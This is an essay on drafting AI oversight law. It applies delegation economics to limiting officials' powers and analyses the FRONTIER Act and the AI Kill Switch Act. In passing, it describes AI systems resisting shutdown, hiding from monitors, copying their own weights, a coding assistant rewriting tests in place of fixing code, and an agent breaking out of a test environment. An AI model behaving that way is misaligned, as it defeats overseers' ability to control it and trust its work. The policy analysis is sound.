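Samuel Bowles, an economist who has collected much of this research, gives an example from public service in *The Moral Economy* (2016). In December 2001 Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Over the following year the firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. The commissioner had also cancelled their holiday bonuses, so the increase may owe as much to an ordinary labour dispute as to injured pride. Bowles argues that governments should design rules and penalties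 so that people don't read them as an insult, rather than give them up.

Vermeule adds that rules built on suspicion may affect who takes the job. Public-spirited people dislike working under constant monitoring, so it will deter them more than it deters knaves. Brennan and Buchanan predict the opposite effect, that offices with wide discretion attract the people who most want to use power over others, just as an auction for a monopoly attracts whoever intends to exploit it most. Neither prediction comes with much evidence about officials.

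Both could be right, because they concern different kinds of rule. Monitoring and paperwork burden an honest official every day. A cap on what the implementer may do makes the office less attractive to someone who wants to punish enemies, and an honest official will rarely notice it. Drafters worried about crowding out therefore have some reason to prefer limiting what officials can order over supervising them closely.

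### What economists know about delegation

Economists study this choice as a problem between a principal, who sets the rules, and an agent, who knows more about the facts. The principal can't pay the agent to behave well, and controls only which actions the agent may choose from. In AI oversight, the drafter is the principal and the implementer is the agent. The drafter wants to leave the implementer some discretion because the implementer will see the actual danger, but wants to limit that discretion because the implementer may have different aims.

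Bengt Holmström set out the problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In the simplest version, the danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent always wants to go further than the principal by a known amount *b*, the bias. The best rule lets the agent do anything up to a cap of 1 − *b*. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the cap is 0.5 and the agent will choose it whatever the danger, so the principal gains nothing from allowing discretion.

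Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano (1991) worked out the best set of permitted actions for a wider range of biases, and found that it can have gaps. For example, a legislature might let an official issue a warning or a full suspension but nothing in between, so that the official can't shade every decision slightly in the direction they prefer. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek identified the conditions under which a single unbroken range is best, with a cap or a floor (the least the rule lets the implementer do). Their conditions cover many of the standard cases, which is useful because caps and floors are easy to write into statutes.

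One result of these models, which political scientists call the ally principle, is that a principal should give more discretion to an agent with similar preferences. American legislators appear to follow it. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied 257 major laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress left agencies less discretion when the other party held the presidency.

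The ally principle is risky advice for someone drafting a permanent statute, because the discretion remains after the ally leaves. Hume ended his essay with a similar difficulty. The British crown passed between people of very different ambition and ability, so the same amount of power could be too much for one monarch and too little for the next.

### An illustrative model of a cap and a floor

The next example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A danger *t* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An official sees it and issues an order of some strength. The drafter wants the strength to equal *t*, and any difference costs the drafter its square, (action − *t*)². The drafter doesn't know which of three officials will hold the post:

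- With probability 0.6 the official is faithful and chooses *t*.
- With probability 0.2 the official is zealous and chooses *t* + 0.3.
- With probability 0.2 the official is neglectful and chooses *t* − 0.3.

Actions above 1 represent orders harsher than any danger could justify, and actions below 0 represent active obstruction, such as telling other agencies to leave a developer alone. When a cap or floor rules out an official's preferred action, the official takes the nearest permitted one. The table shows the average loss under five possible rules.

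| Rule | Cost if faithful | Cost if zealous or neglectful | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0 | 0.090 | 0.036 |
| Floor 0, cap 1 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.029 |
| Floor 0.15, cap 0.85 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| Floor 0.3, cap 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.032 |
| Fixed action of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Removing all discretion leads to by far the largest average loss, more than twice the loss from having no rule at all. Forbidding only the orders that no danger could justify achieves much of the possible improvement. A faithful official loses nothing under such a ban, so legislators should be able to agree on it even if they disagree about how common bad officials are.

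The best cap and floor, 0.85 and 0.15, cut the average cost to 0.025. A drafter who follows Hume strictly and considers only the worst official would tighten them to 0.7 and 0.3. This lowers the worst official's cost from 0.060 to 0.054, but it makes the faithful official's cost eight times as large and raises the average to 0.032. Tightening a loose rule helps a great deal at first, but the last bit of protection against a bad official mostly hampers good ones. In this example, at least, a drafter does best by leaning towards the worst case, as Brennan and Buchanan advise, but stopping before reaching it, as Vermeule advises.

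#### Where the formulas come from

Let *b* be the size of the bias, *p* the chance of a zealous official, *q* the chance of a neglectful one, and *c* the cap. Assume *b* is at most 0.5.

A zealous official overshoots by *b* until the order reaches the cap at *t* = *c* − *b*. For every greater danger, the official issues an order of strength *c*. The average cost under this official is *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3. As the cap rises, this cost changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)².

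The cap constrains a faithful official only when the danger exceeds *c*, and the average loss from this is (1 − *c*)³/3. Raising the cap reduces this loss at the rate (1 − *c*)². A neglectful official never wants to go above 1 − *b*, and the best cap is never lower than that, so it doesn't affect this official.

At the best cap, these effects balance when weighted by the chance of each official:

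*p*[*b*² − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p* − *q*)(1 − *c*)² = 0

This simplifies to *pb*² = (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)², which gives the cap:

*c* = 1 − *b*√(*p*/(1 − *q*))

The same reasoning from the other end gives the floor:

*f* = *b*√(*q*/(1 − *p*))

With *b* = 0.3 and *p* = *q* = 0.2, both square roots equal 0.5, so the cap is 0.85 and the floor is 0.15.

Under these formulas, doubling the chance of a zealous official to 0.4 while *q* stays at 0.2 lowers the cap to 0.79 but raises the floor slightly, from 0.15 to 0.17. A floor never constrains a zealous official. It does harm only when a faithful official would rightly do less, and a faithful official is now less likely. Fear of overreach is therefore a reason to lower the cap, but not to weaken the duties that make officials act.

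The model can also quantify the ally principle's risk. Suppose the drafter is certain that the official will be faithful for the first four years of a twelve-year law, and expects the original mix of officials afterwards. Over the whole period, *p* and *q* average 0.13 and the best single cap is 0.88, but a drafter who considered only the first four years would set no cap.

### What the model leaves out

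An honest official who misreads the danger by 0.3 issues the same order as a zealous one who reads it correctly, so the same cap limits the damage from both. That is useful, given how hard it was to tell hostility from carelessness in June 2026. But the model simplifies in several ways that matter for AI.

Its cost function gives equal weight to orders that are too strong and orders that are too weak. If undershooting is four times as bad as overshooting by the same amount, because a missed danger could kill people, the best cap rises from 0.85 to about 0.93 and the floor doubles to 0.3. If the main worry is an administration silencing its critics, the cap and floor should fall instead. People who disagree about how much discretion AI officials should have may be disagreeing about this ratio, and it would help if they made that explicit.

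The model also assumes that somebody enforces the limits. A cap is fairly easy to enforce, because a company that receives an excessive order will complain and can often sue. A floor is harder to enforce, because a neglectful official breaches it by doing nothing, and the people at risk may never find out. In practice a floor needs another mechanism, such as a duty that takes effect even if the official does nothing.

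The official here chooses only how strong an order is. Real officials also choose targets and timing, and a hostile one can do a lot of damage with an order that is mild by any general measure. A two-week suspension may be well under the cap and still ruin a company whose product launch falls in those two weeks. A cap on strength also doesn't stop an official from applying lawful orders only to enemies.

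Finally, the formulas hold *p* and *q* fixed. If crowding out is real, tighter rules would raise both by driving off faithful officials, and the best limits would be looser than the formulas give. If Brennan and Buchanan are right about who seeks power, tighter rules would lower *p*, and the limits should be tighter. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so a drafter can rely more on the direction of the results than on their exact values.

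### Many decisions and an unknown official

Alexander Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) deals with an implementer, or agent, whose preferences the principal doesn't know at all. The agent makes many similar decisions, and Frankel looks for the rule that works best for the principal if the agent has the worst preferences it might have. That rule limits the decisions as a group and leaves the agent to allocate them. For example, a school that doesn't know whether a teacher grades harshly or generously can fix the number of each grade. Either kind of teacher will then give the top grades to the students they think are best, as the school wanted. Frankel calls this aligned delegation because every type of agent acts as if it shared the principal's preferences.

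An AI statute could use the same idea for audits. Suppose an agency must examine exactly five of twenty frontier models in depth each year. A zealous director would like to examine all twenty and a neglectful one none, but both must pick five. If both prefer to examine the most dangerous models, they will pick the same five. The drafter then gets a sensible choice without knowing which kind of director will be in charge.

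The result depends on the official being biased towards doing too much or too little everywhere. A quota doesn't stop a director with a grudge against one developer from putting its models on the list every year. Quotas also fit badly when there are few decisions. If eight of the twenty models are dangerous, three go without a full examination. A quota would make no sense for emergency orders. Frankel's approach suits routine inspection, where an agency makes enough choices for the numbers to even out and a listed developer faces some inconvenience rather than a shutdown.

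### Why drafters who expect to lose office tie their successors' hands

In the models so far, the drafter wants good policy. Political scientists have studied what real legislators do when they expect opponents to take over, and these legislators have more mixed motives.

Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) describes a problem he calls political uncertainty. A coalition in power can build an agency to its liking, but its opponents may soon control it. So the coalition protects its policy by writing detailed criteria, deadlines and procedures into the statute, which bind its own appointees as well as later ones. Opponents with enough votes to demand a compromise add their own restrictions, some of them meant to make the agency fail. Moe concluded that American agencies are often ineffective because their designers had other priorities.

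Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast take a more favourable view of procedure in articles from 1987 and 1989. A legislature can't foresee every decision an agency will face, but it can decide who takes part in those decisions and who has to prove what. If the agency must give notice and hear comments, the law's supporters learn of its plans in time to object. The drafters can also assign the burden of proof so that doubtful cases tend to go to the side they favour. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast call this "stacking the deck", and they argue that it can keep an agency close to the original bargain without constant supervision. In an AI law, whether a developer must prove that a model is safe or an agency must prove that it is dangerous could matter more than the official's nominal powers.

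In a 2002 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Rui de Figueiredo asked which groups would insulate their policies. Insulation makes a policy last longer but work less well. A group that expects to win most elections gains little from it, since the group will soon return to office and can restore what it wants. In de Figueiredo's model, mainly weak groups insulate, because they rarely hold office and want to lock in what they can when they do.

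Drafters of AI oversight rules who expect to keep power will tend to leave wide discretion, while those who expect to lose it will tend to write limits, sometimes ones that damage the agency. Neither group is working out how much discretion to give an unknown official. Legislators come closest to writing for an unknown official when the next election looks too close to call, or when a law takes effect only after the next presidential election, so that none of them knows whose appointee will use it. But a delayed law gives no protection if the danger arrives before it takes effect.

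### Keeping options open without widening emergency powers

Some writers on AI think it is a mistake to limit discretion while so little is known about the technology. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and they note that a competent agency takes years to build. If both are true, they write, a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted money is still worth paying for.

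Their list consists mostly of ways for government to learn things and employ people who understand them: reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, model evaluations, better security at AI companies and higher pay for technical staff. They deliberately leave out expanding emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic seems to them to show the government abusing such powers, although they note that in a real emergency one might want officials to exclude a company from defence supply chains quickly. Their position is much more cautious than its name suggests, because the options they want to give government would add to its competence without adding much to its power to hurt people.

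That distinction is useful, and the 2025 handover gives it some support, since testing skills survived it better than written duties did. In the model, expertise reduces the errors of careless officials without raising the cap on zealous ones. It does little about a hostile official who understands the evidence and ignores it. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to restrain agencies that go too far, which works against a rogue agency but fails when the White House itself is the hostile implementer.

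Winter and Bullock ask for wider discretion over definitions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Correcting the bill's figure would have taken a new statute, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. They are right that a fixed number goes out of date. But an official who can define who is covered can also exempt a friend or single out a critic, without issuing any order that a court would recognise as punishment.

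A cap and a floor could apply to the definition too. A statute might let the agency raise or lower a threshold by up to half each year, require it to apply the same threshold to every developer, and keep the old figure in force until the agency publishes its reasons for a new one. A careless agency would then leave an outdated rule in place instead of no rule, and a hostile one would have to change every developer's obligations to target a single company.

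## Limits on what the implementer may order

The cap in the delegation model was a single number, but a statute limits the implementer through several clauses. These specify who may use a power, what that person must find before using it, whom an order binds, what it may require, how long it lasts, and whether officials can use another law instead. Howard Lutnick's export letter of June 2026 gave no supporting evidence, no condition for lifting the controls and no end date.

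Six weeks later, two bills with very different approaches reached the U.S. House of Representatives. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), while Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Most of the FRONTIER Act concerns reporting and audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached", referring to section 8, which creates an emergency order. The Kill Switch Act is shorter and mainly requires companies to be able to shut their systems down, but it also lets officials order them to do so.

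Neither bill seems to have left committee by late November 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends. Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but no new bill text has followed. Unless Congress passes them by early January, both bills will die and would have to be reintroduced.

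| Clause | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary, after consulting a subordinate | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| What they must find | An "imminent catastrophic risk", in writing; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order | That a "covered incident" has occurred |
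| Whom an order binds | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop |
| What it may require | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use, in whole or part | Action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident |
| How long it lasts | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final | No end date |
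| Renewal | Unlimited, each time on a new finding | Unnecessary |
| Other federal powers | Closed, if officials act because of imminent catastrophic risk | Open |

The clauses on who decides offer little protection against a hostile president. Every official they name answers to the president, and under both bills the secretary must consult the others but does not need their agreement.

### Findings that an official could stretch

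Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone build a weapon with information that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A secretary who wanted to suspend a chatbot because of its politics would therefore have to make a far-fetched claim about weapons or mass casualties.

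The word "imminent" is a much weaker limit. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself need not be close. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen poses a present risk for as long as it is available, even if nobody is planning an attack. A hostile secretary could therefore plausibly find an imminent risk in almost any leading model with strong hacking or biological skills, and leave its rivals alone. Drafters could close most of this gap by requiring a finding that the harm is likely to occur within a stated period, such as 60 days, unless the government acts.

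Section 8 also requires a technical assessment, but only if the secretary has already published methods relevant to the finding. It doesn't require the secretary to publish any. A careless secretary might never publish them, and a hostile one has a reason not to.

The Kill Switch Act sets a harm threshold for only one of its four kinds of covered incident, unintended conduct, which must kill at least 10 people or cause $100 million in economic damage. The other three are interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, paraphrases this for Reuters as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the definition doesn't require risk. A programming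 assistant that rewrites a test instead of fixing the code arguably meets it. Models often do such things, so a hostile secretary could find a covered incident at nearly any company large enough for the bill to cover.

The word "operator" broadens the definition further. One of the bill's examples is a system that disobeys its developer or operator in a "high-stakes context". If the Pentagon runs a model that refuses to help with mass surveillance because its developer trained it to refuse, a secretary could call that refusal a loss of control. The developer would reply that it intended the refusal, and might win in court, but the text supports both readings.

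The definition lists four examples after the word "including", so they illustrate the general phrase without limiting it. Replacing "including" with "limited to" would help, because an official would then have to show that one of the listed events had happened, such as a system gaining access to its own weights without permission. The disobedience example would still need to be narrowed to disobeying the developer's instructions. Requiring a minimum number of deaths would be worse, because a model that copies its own weights should worry people before anyone dies.

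The same bill can be too narrow for a careful official facing a real danger. A covered incident must have "occurred", so clear evidence that a model is about to help with an attack isn't enough. The incident must also take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The test exemption arguably ended when the agent left its controlled environment, but the bill still wouldn't clearly cover an unreleased model. The text has a print date of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure,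 so its drafters probably weren't thinking of such a case.

The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use as well as deployment, and it lets officials act before an incident occurs. This gives them a better chance of acting in time, but the Act's broad reading of "imminent" also gives them more opportunity to act without good reason.

### What an order may contain

Only the Kill Switch Act requires orders to be proportionate. That gives a judge a standard for reviewing them, though "nature and immediacy" are odd measures for an incident that is already over. The bill then lists measures that an order "may include", from cutting off single accounts to a complete shutdown, and this wording also allows measures not on the list.

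Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act achieves a similar result by requiring the secretary to rescind an order "in whole or in part" if lifting it to that extent would not bring back an imminent catastrophic risk. For example, if a ban on hacking requests would remove the danger, the secretary has to lift the rest of a total suspension. This test is stricter than proportionality because the secretary must assess each part of the order separately. But it applies only after the order has taken effect, so a developer may lose some days of business to an order that was too broad from the start.

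An order under section 8 must also state the criteria for ending it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. These requirements would have changed the June episode more than the time limits would have, because the export controls lasted 18 days, well under the 45 days a provisional order allows. For part of that time, officials gave the developer different accounts of what would satisfy them, and a written condition would have committed them to one account.

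Both bills let officials target particular people. A FRONTIER Act order may restrict use "with respect to particular persons or categories of persons", which allows a narrow response to a foreign intelligence service but could also cover every foreigner, as the June letter did. The Kill Switch Act is more worrying. After a covered incident, an order may suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the company's terms of service. A hostile secretary could use a minor malfunction to cut off a newspaper or campaign group. The order would have to be proportionate to the malfunction, and it is hard to see how cutting off a newspaper or campaign group could be, but the bill would be safer if it required a connection between the account and the incident.

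A careless official is more likely to make a mistake with the FRONTIER Act's treatment of later models. Unless a suspension order provides otherwise, it also covers any new model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Developers often train new models on material that older ones have written, so an official who overlooks this default could halt a product's successor without meaning to. If an order covered derived models only if it explicitly included them, accidental overreach would be less likely, but a developer could evade a hasty order by training a near-copy.

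Companies are unlikely to ignore a doubtful order to test whether it is valid. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $10 million a day and prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations, and the Kill Switch Act allows fines of $20 million a day.

### Renewing an order, or forgetting about it

Orders under the Kill Switch Act last until someone ends them. The company can ask for reconsideration and go to court, but the bill sets no date by which officials must review an order. A hostile secretary can therefore keep a model offline for years with one determination, and a careless one may do the same by changing jobs without closing the file.

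Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile secretary must do more work to keep a model offline. A provisional order lasts 45 days, and the final order and each renewal last 90 days each. Three renewals would therefore keep a model offline for 405 days, and fifteen would keep it offline for longer than a presidential term. Each renewal requires a new written finding based on the facts at that time, so the secretary must explain again why the danger persists, and a court can review that explanation.

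American experience with renewable emergencies suggests that requiring a fresh finding for each renewal matters more than setting an expiry date. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes little more than a notice. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and successive presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. A secretary who could renew an AI order by notice would probably do the same, because letting a safety order lapse is politically riskier than renewing it. Requiring the secretary to defend each renewal on current facts makes automatic renewal harder.

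Drafters could also limit the total length of an order. For example, the secretary could renew an order once, for a total of 225 days, and any further renewal could require the agreement of someone outside the administration. Or drafters could raise the standard for each renewal, so that the secretary must also explain why the developer's corrections have failed.

The bill also forbids a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different, so an official can't let one order lapse and immediately reissue it. A hostile secretary could try to get around this by suspending one model's public release, then a second model's, then the company's internal use of a third. Each order could last up to 45 days without the full finding, and courts can't ordinarily review a provisional order until a final one exists. A yearly limit on the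 total number of days that provisional orders may restrict any one developer would stop this tactic.

Even one such order can do serious harm. A provisional order can last 45 days, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

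The bar on repeat orders could let a dangerous model return to the market if an official carelessly misses a deadline. The secretary may issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and officials take the full 30 days to decide, the secretary has five days left to issue the final order. If the secretary misses that deadline, the restriction ends, and the secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. Letting the secretary revive a lapsed order once, for up to ten days, would prevent this and add little to what a hostile secretary could do.

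### Closing off other laws

Limiting one power is of little use if officials can use another that has no limits. In June they had no licensing power, so they used export controls. LawAI criticised them for using authorities not designed for frontier AI and for denying the company due process, and called for legislation as soon as possible. Trahan promoted the FRONTIER Act on the same grounds in September. She described existing federal governance as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

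The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause makes section 8 the only route by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with that "purpose or effect", so an official can't avoid it by pressuring the developer's cloud provider. Any action taken on this ground outside section 8 is unenforceable, and the developer can sue to stop it. Another law can authorize such action only if it expressly refers to section 8.

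The last of these provisions addresses a problem that arose under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which made specified procedures the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for intelligence inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the act required. The Justice Department later argued that Congress had permitted this when it authorised military force against al-Qaeda, although the resolution never mentioned wiretaps. In 2008 Congress amended the act to accept only express statutory authorisation. This history supports requiring express words, but it also shows that a determined administration may act first and offer a legal justification after others discover what it has done.

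The FRONTIER Act's clause has a larger gap because it depends on officials' reasons for acting. It applies if they act "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which covers mixed motives but not unrelated ones. The June letter cited military-intelligence uses, and the Pentagon had cited sabotage of its supply chain. Officials could cite either again and argue that section 8 did not apply. A developer in Anthropic's position could answer that the jailbreak was the real reason and that the feared cyberattacks met the catastrophic threshold, but it would need evidence of what officials were thinking.

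The gap also gives officials more freedom when their evidence is weaker. If they have strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe, they must follow section 8, with its findings and time limits. If their evidence shows only a distant or smaller risk, the exclusivity clause doesn't apply, and they may use an export control that has no end date. Drafters could fix this by making the clause depend on what an action does, so that any order to suspend a commercial frontier model would have to meet section 8's limits on duration and content, whatever its stated reason. They would need exceptions for ordinary law enforcement, such as a court injunction in a patent case, and sanctions officials would certainly ask for one too.

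Even then, the clause would do little to limit informal pressure. It might cover a request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6, if officials made the request on catastrophic-risk grounds, but calling a request "unenforceable" doesn't help a company that has chosen to comply.

Exclusivity is a weakness when the responsible agency fails to act. If the commerce secretary ignores a warning, the homeland security secretary can't restrict the model on the same ground, however good the evidence. The president can order the commerce secretary to act or appoint someone who will, but this takes time and assumes the president is paying attention. The Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity clause, so another department could step in, but a hostile administration could also choose whichever statute had the weakest limits. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, their provisions would conflict. Unless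 the later bill expressly mentioned section 8, officials and companies would argue during an emergency over whether the homeland security secretary had any power.

### Power to change who is covered

Both bills let officials change their scope. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce may raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the financial thresholds that determine which developers have heavier duties. The under secretary may not lower any of them, so a hostile official can't use a lower threshold to catch a small critic. Changes require notice and comment and take effect at least 180 days after they are published in final form.

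Letting an official raise the computing threshold is less safe than letting them lower it. An official who opposes oversight could raise it to 10²⁸ and exempt nearly every company at once. The bill requires the under secretary to choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, so a court could strike down an absurd figure. But someone with standing would have to sue, and the companies that benefit from the higher threshold won't do so.

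Carelessness is likely to do more damage here than malice. The under secretary can only raise thresholds, which can only reduce the number of developers covered, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the power as "calibrated to reach" the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The bill tells the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these let developers build dangerous models with less computing, and even a diligent official couldn't lower the threshold in response. A developer that had only ever trained models below 10²⁶ operations also couldn't be subject to an emergency order, and the exclusivity clause wouldn't protect it.

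The Kill Switch Act goes to the other extreme by requiring the homeland security secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The secretary must consider national security, the burden on small businesses, and a system's capabilities and manner of release, but also any "other factors as the Secretary determines relevant", which makes most of the preceding guidance ineffective. A secretary could redefine "covered entity" to cover a single company or to exclude a friend. The few fixed limits are that the secretary must act by rule, which courts can review for arbitrariness, and that purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

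A careless secretary would probably miss the first deadline. Commerce took more than ten months after Biden's 2023 order to propose its reporting regulation. Missing the deadline would be fairly harmless, since the bill contains working definitions that apply until a rule changes them. But one of those definitions would cover fewer systems as computing prices fell. It covers a system if its computing would cost over $100 million at the prevailing cloud price, so a model that needed $150 million of computing would no longer be covered if prices fell by half, even though it would be just as dangerous.

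A cap and a floor on each year's change would avoid the worst problems in both bills. The Kill Switch Act's fallback definitions are worth keeping too.

### End dates for whole statutes

Statutes, like orders, can have an expiry date, which drafters call a sunset clause. It protects against overreach by making Congress decide again whether officials should still have a power. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, a June discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have overridden state AI rules for three years. A three-year limit makes sense for a restriction that Congress might regret.

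The same time limit would work differently on the authorities of CAISI, the federal centre that tests models. CAISI can't switch anything off, so ending its authorities would do little to restrain a hostile administration, and an administration that wanted no testing could simply let them expire. If Congress gave CAISI three years of authority in 2027, the renewal would fall in 2030, under a president elected in 2028. That president could veto it, and 41 senators could usually block it first, whereas the same 60-vote hurdle would protect a permanent statute from repeal. Skilled staff might also start leaving in 2029 because they wouldn't know whether Congress would keep their jobs.

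Congress can let a law lapse even when no one strongly opposes it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share information about hacking, expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of the following January. Drafters who want sunsets would do better to put them on coercive powers, such as emergency orders, and make testing and reporting permanent. The exclusivity clause should still outlast the power it accompanies, because if all of section 8 expired, officials would regain the unlimited powers that the clause had blocked.

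### Amodei's proposal to block training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers what he calls an early outline of legislation for frontier developers, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

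In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had set out a related framework with more definite limits. According to Quartz, it would let the government block or delay the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. It would cover models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

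A finding that justifies holding a training run is harder to check than one that justifies blocking a deployment. Officials can test a finished model and publish the score, but before a training run they have only the developer's plans and the behaviour of earlier models. Their finding is therefore a forecast, and an outsider will struggle to tell a careful forecast from a pretext. A statute based on the outline would need stricter limits on how long a hold can last than on the evidence needed to impose it. It might let officials hold a run for 30 days while they examine the plans, and require them to identify a specific defect in the developer's safeguards before holding it longer.

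The waiting period is the safer of the two ideas. It would apply to every developer and end automatically, which leaves little for a hostile official to manipulate or a careless one to forget. Its weak point is the phrase "much stronger". If an official decides case by case which models qualify, each decision could delay a chosen company by up to three months. Published tests that every developer takes would reduce that risk, but they would also give developers a reason to score just below the threshold.

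David Sacks, the Trump adviser who defended the June order, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes regulators who come to serve the companies they oversee. The objection has some merit. Large developers can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than new ones can, and an official who blocks a challenger's training run helps its established rivals. But the plan would slow Anthropic too, and a wait before using the strongest models would most hurt whichever company has them. Amodei's motives matter less than what a captured official could do with the powers, because such an official is another hostile implementer, one who favours an industry instead of a party. High coverage thresholds and published findings limit both kinds of implementer.

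### When the emergency is real

The FRONTIER Act lets officials act quickly in an emergency. This answers part of the objection that all these limits will fail when officials need to act at once and can't know how long the danger will last. The secretary can issue a provisional order before completing the full finding or any technical assessment, and can skip advance notice if there is no time for it. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. Commerce could take a model offline about as fast as it did in June, and most of the limits begin to matter only in the following weeks.

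The objection is stronger for dangers that last a long time or involve many developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. Separate 90-day orders against individual companies would be a poor way to carry out such a slowdown. But a slowdown lasting years leaves Congress time to legislate, and a secretary who could impose one alone would hold far more power than an emergency requires. Justice Robert Jackson gave the general reason for caution in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. He thought the Constitution's framers had suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies."

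Limits on scope are more likely to fail in an emergency than limits on time. A secretary with proof of an imminent attack can do nothing under section 8 if the model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and its developer has never trained a larger one, and nothing under the Kill Switch Act until an incident has occurred. Officials would then look for another statute to interpret more broadly than it was meant, and many people would want them to. A short reserve power would give them a lawful alternative. It could cover a model of any size for seven days, require written evidence of an imminent mass-casualty attack, and bar a second order on the same facts. Seven days is long enough to warn possible targets and start fixing the model. A hostile secretary could still use the power to ruin a product launch, which is a real drawback, but could not keep a company shut until it gave in.

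## Rights to challenge an order

Time limits and required findings restrain an official only if someone can enforce them. Usually the developer that received the order does this through a review right, a legal right to have someone other than the original decision-maker examine a decision. American courts presume that they may review most agency orders, but how much this helps a company whose model is already offline depends on the wording of each statute.

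### From notice to remedy

A challenge starts with notice, in which the official tells the developer what the order requires and which law authorises it. Notice ideally comes before the order takes effect, so that the developer can point out a mistake, such as a test run on the wrong version of a model. If officials can skip this step, they can take a model offline and drive away its customers before hearing the developer's side.

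The official should also give written reasons for the order. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court has judged agency actions on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. A hostile official who doesn't have to give reasons can act first and let the lawyers find a justification later.

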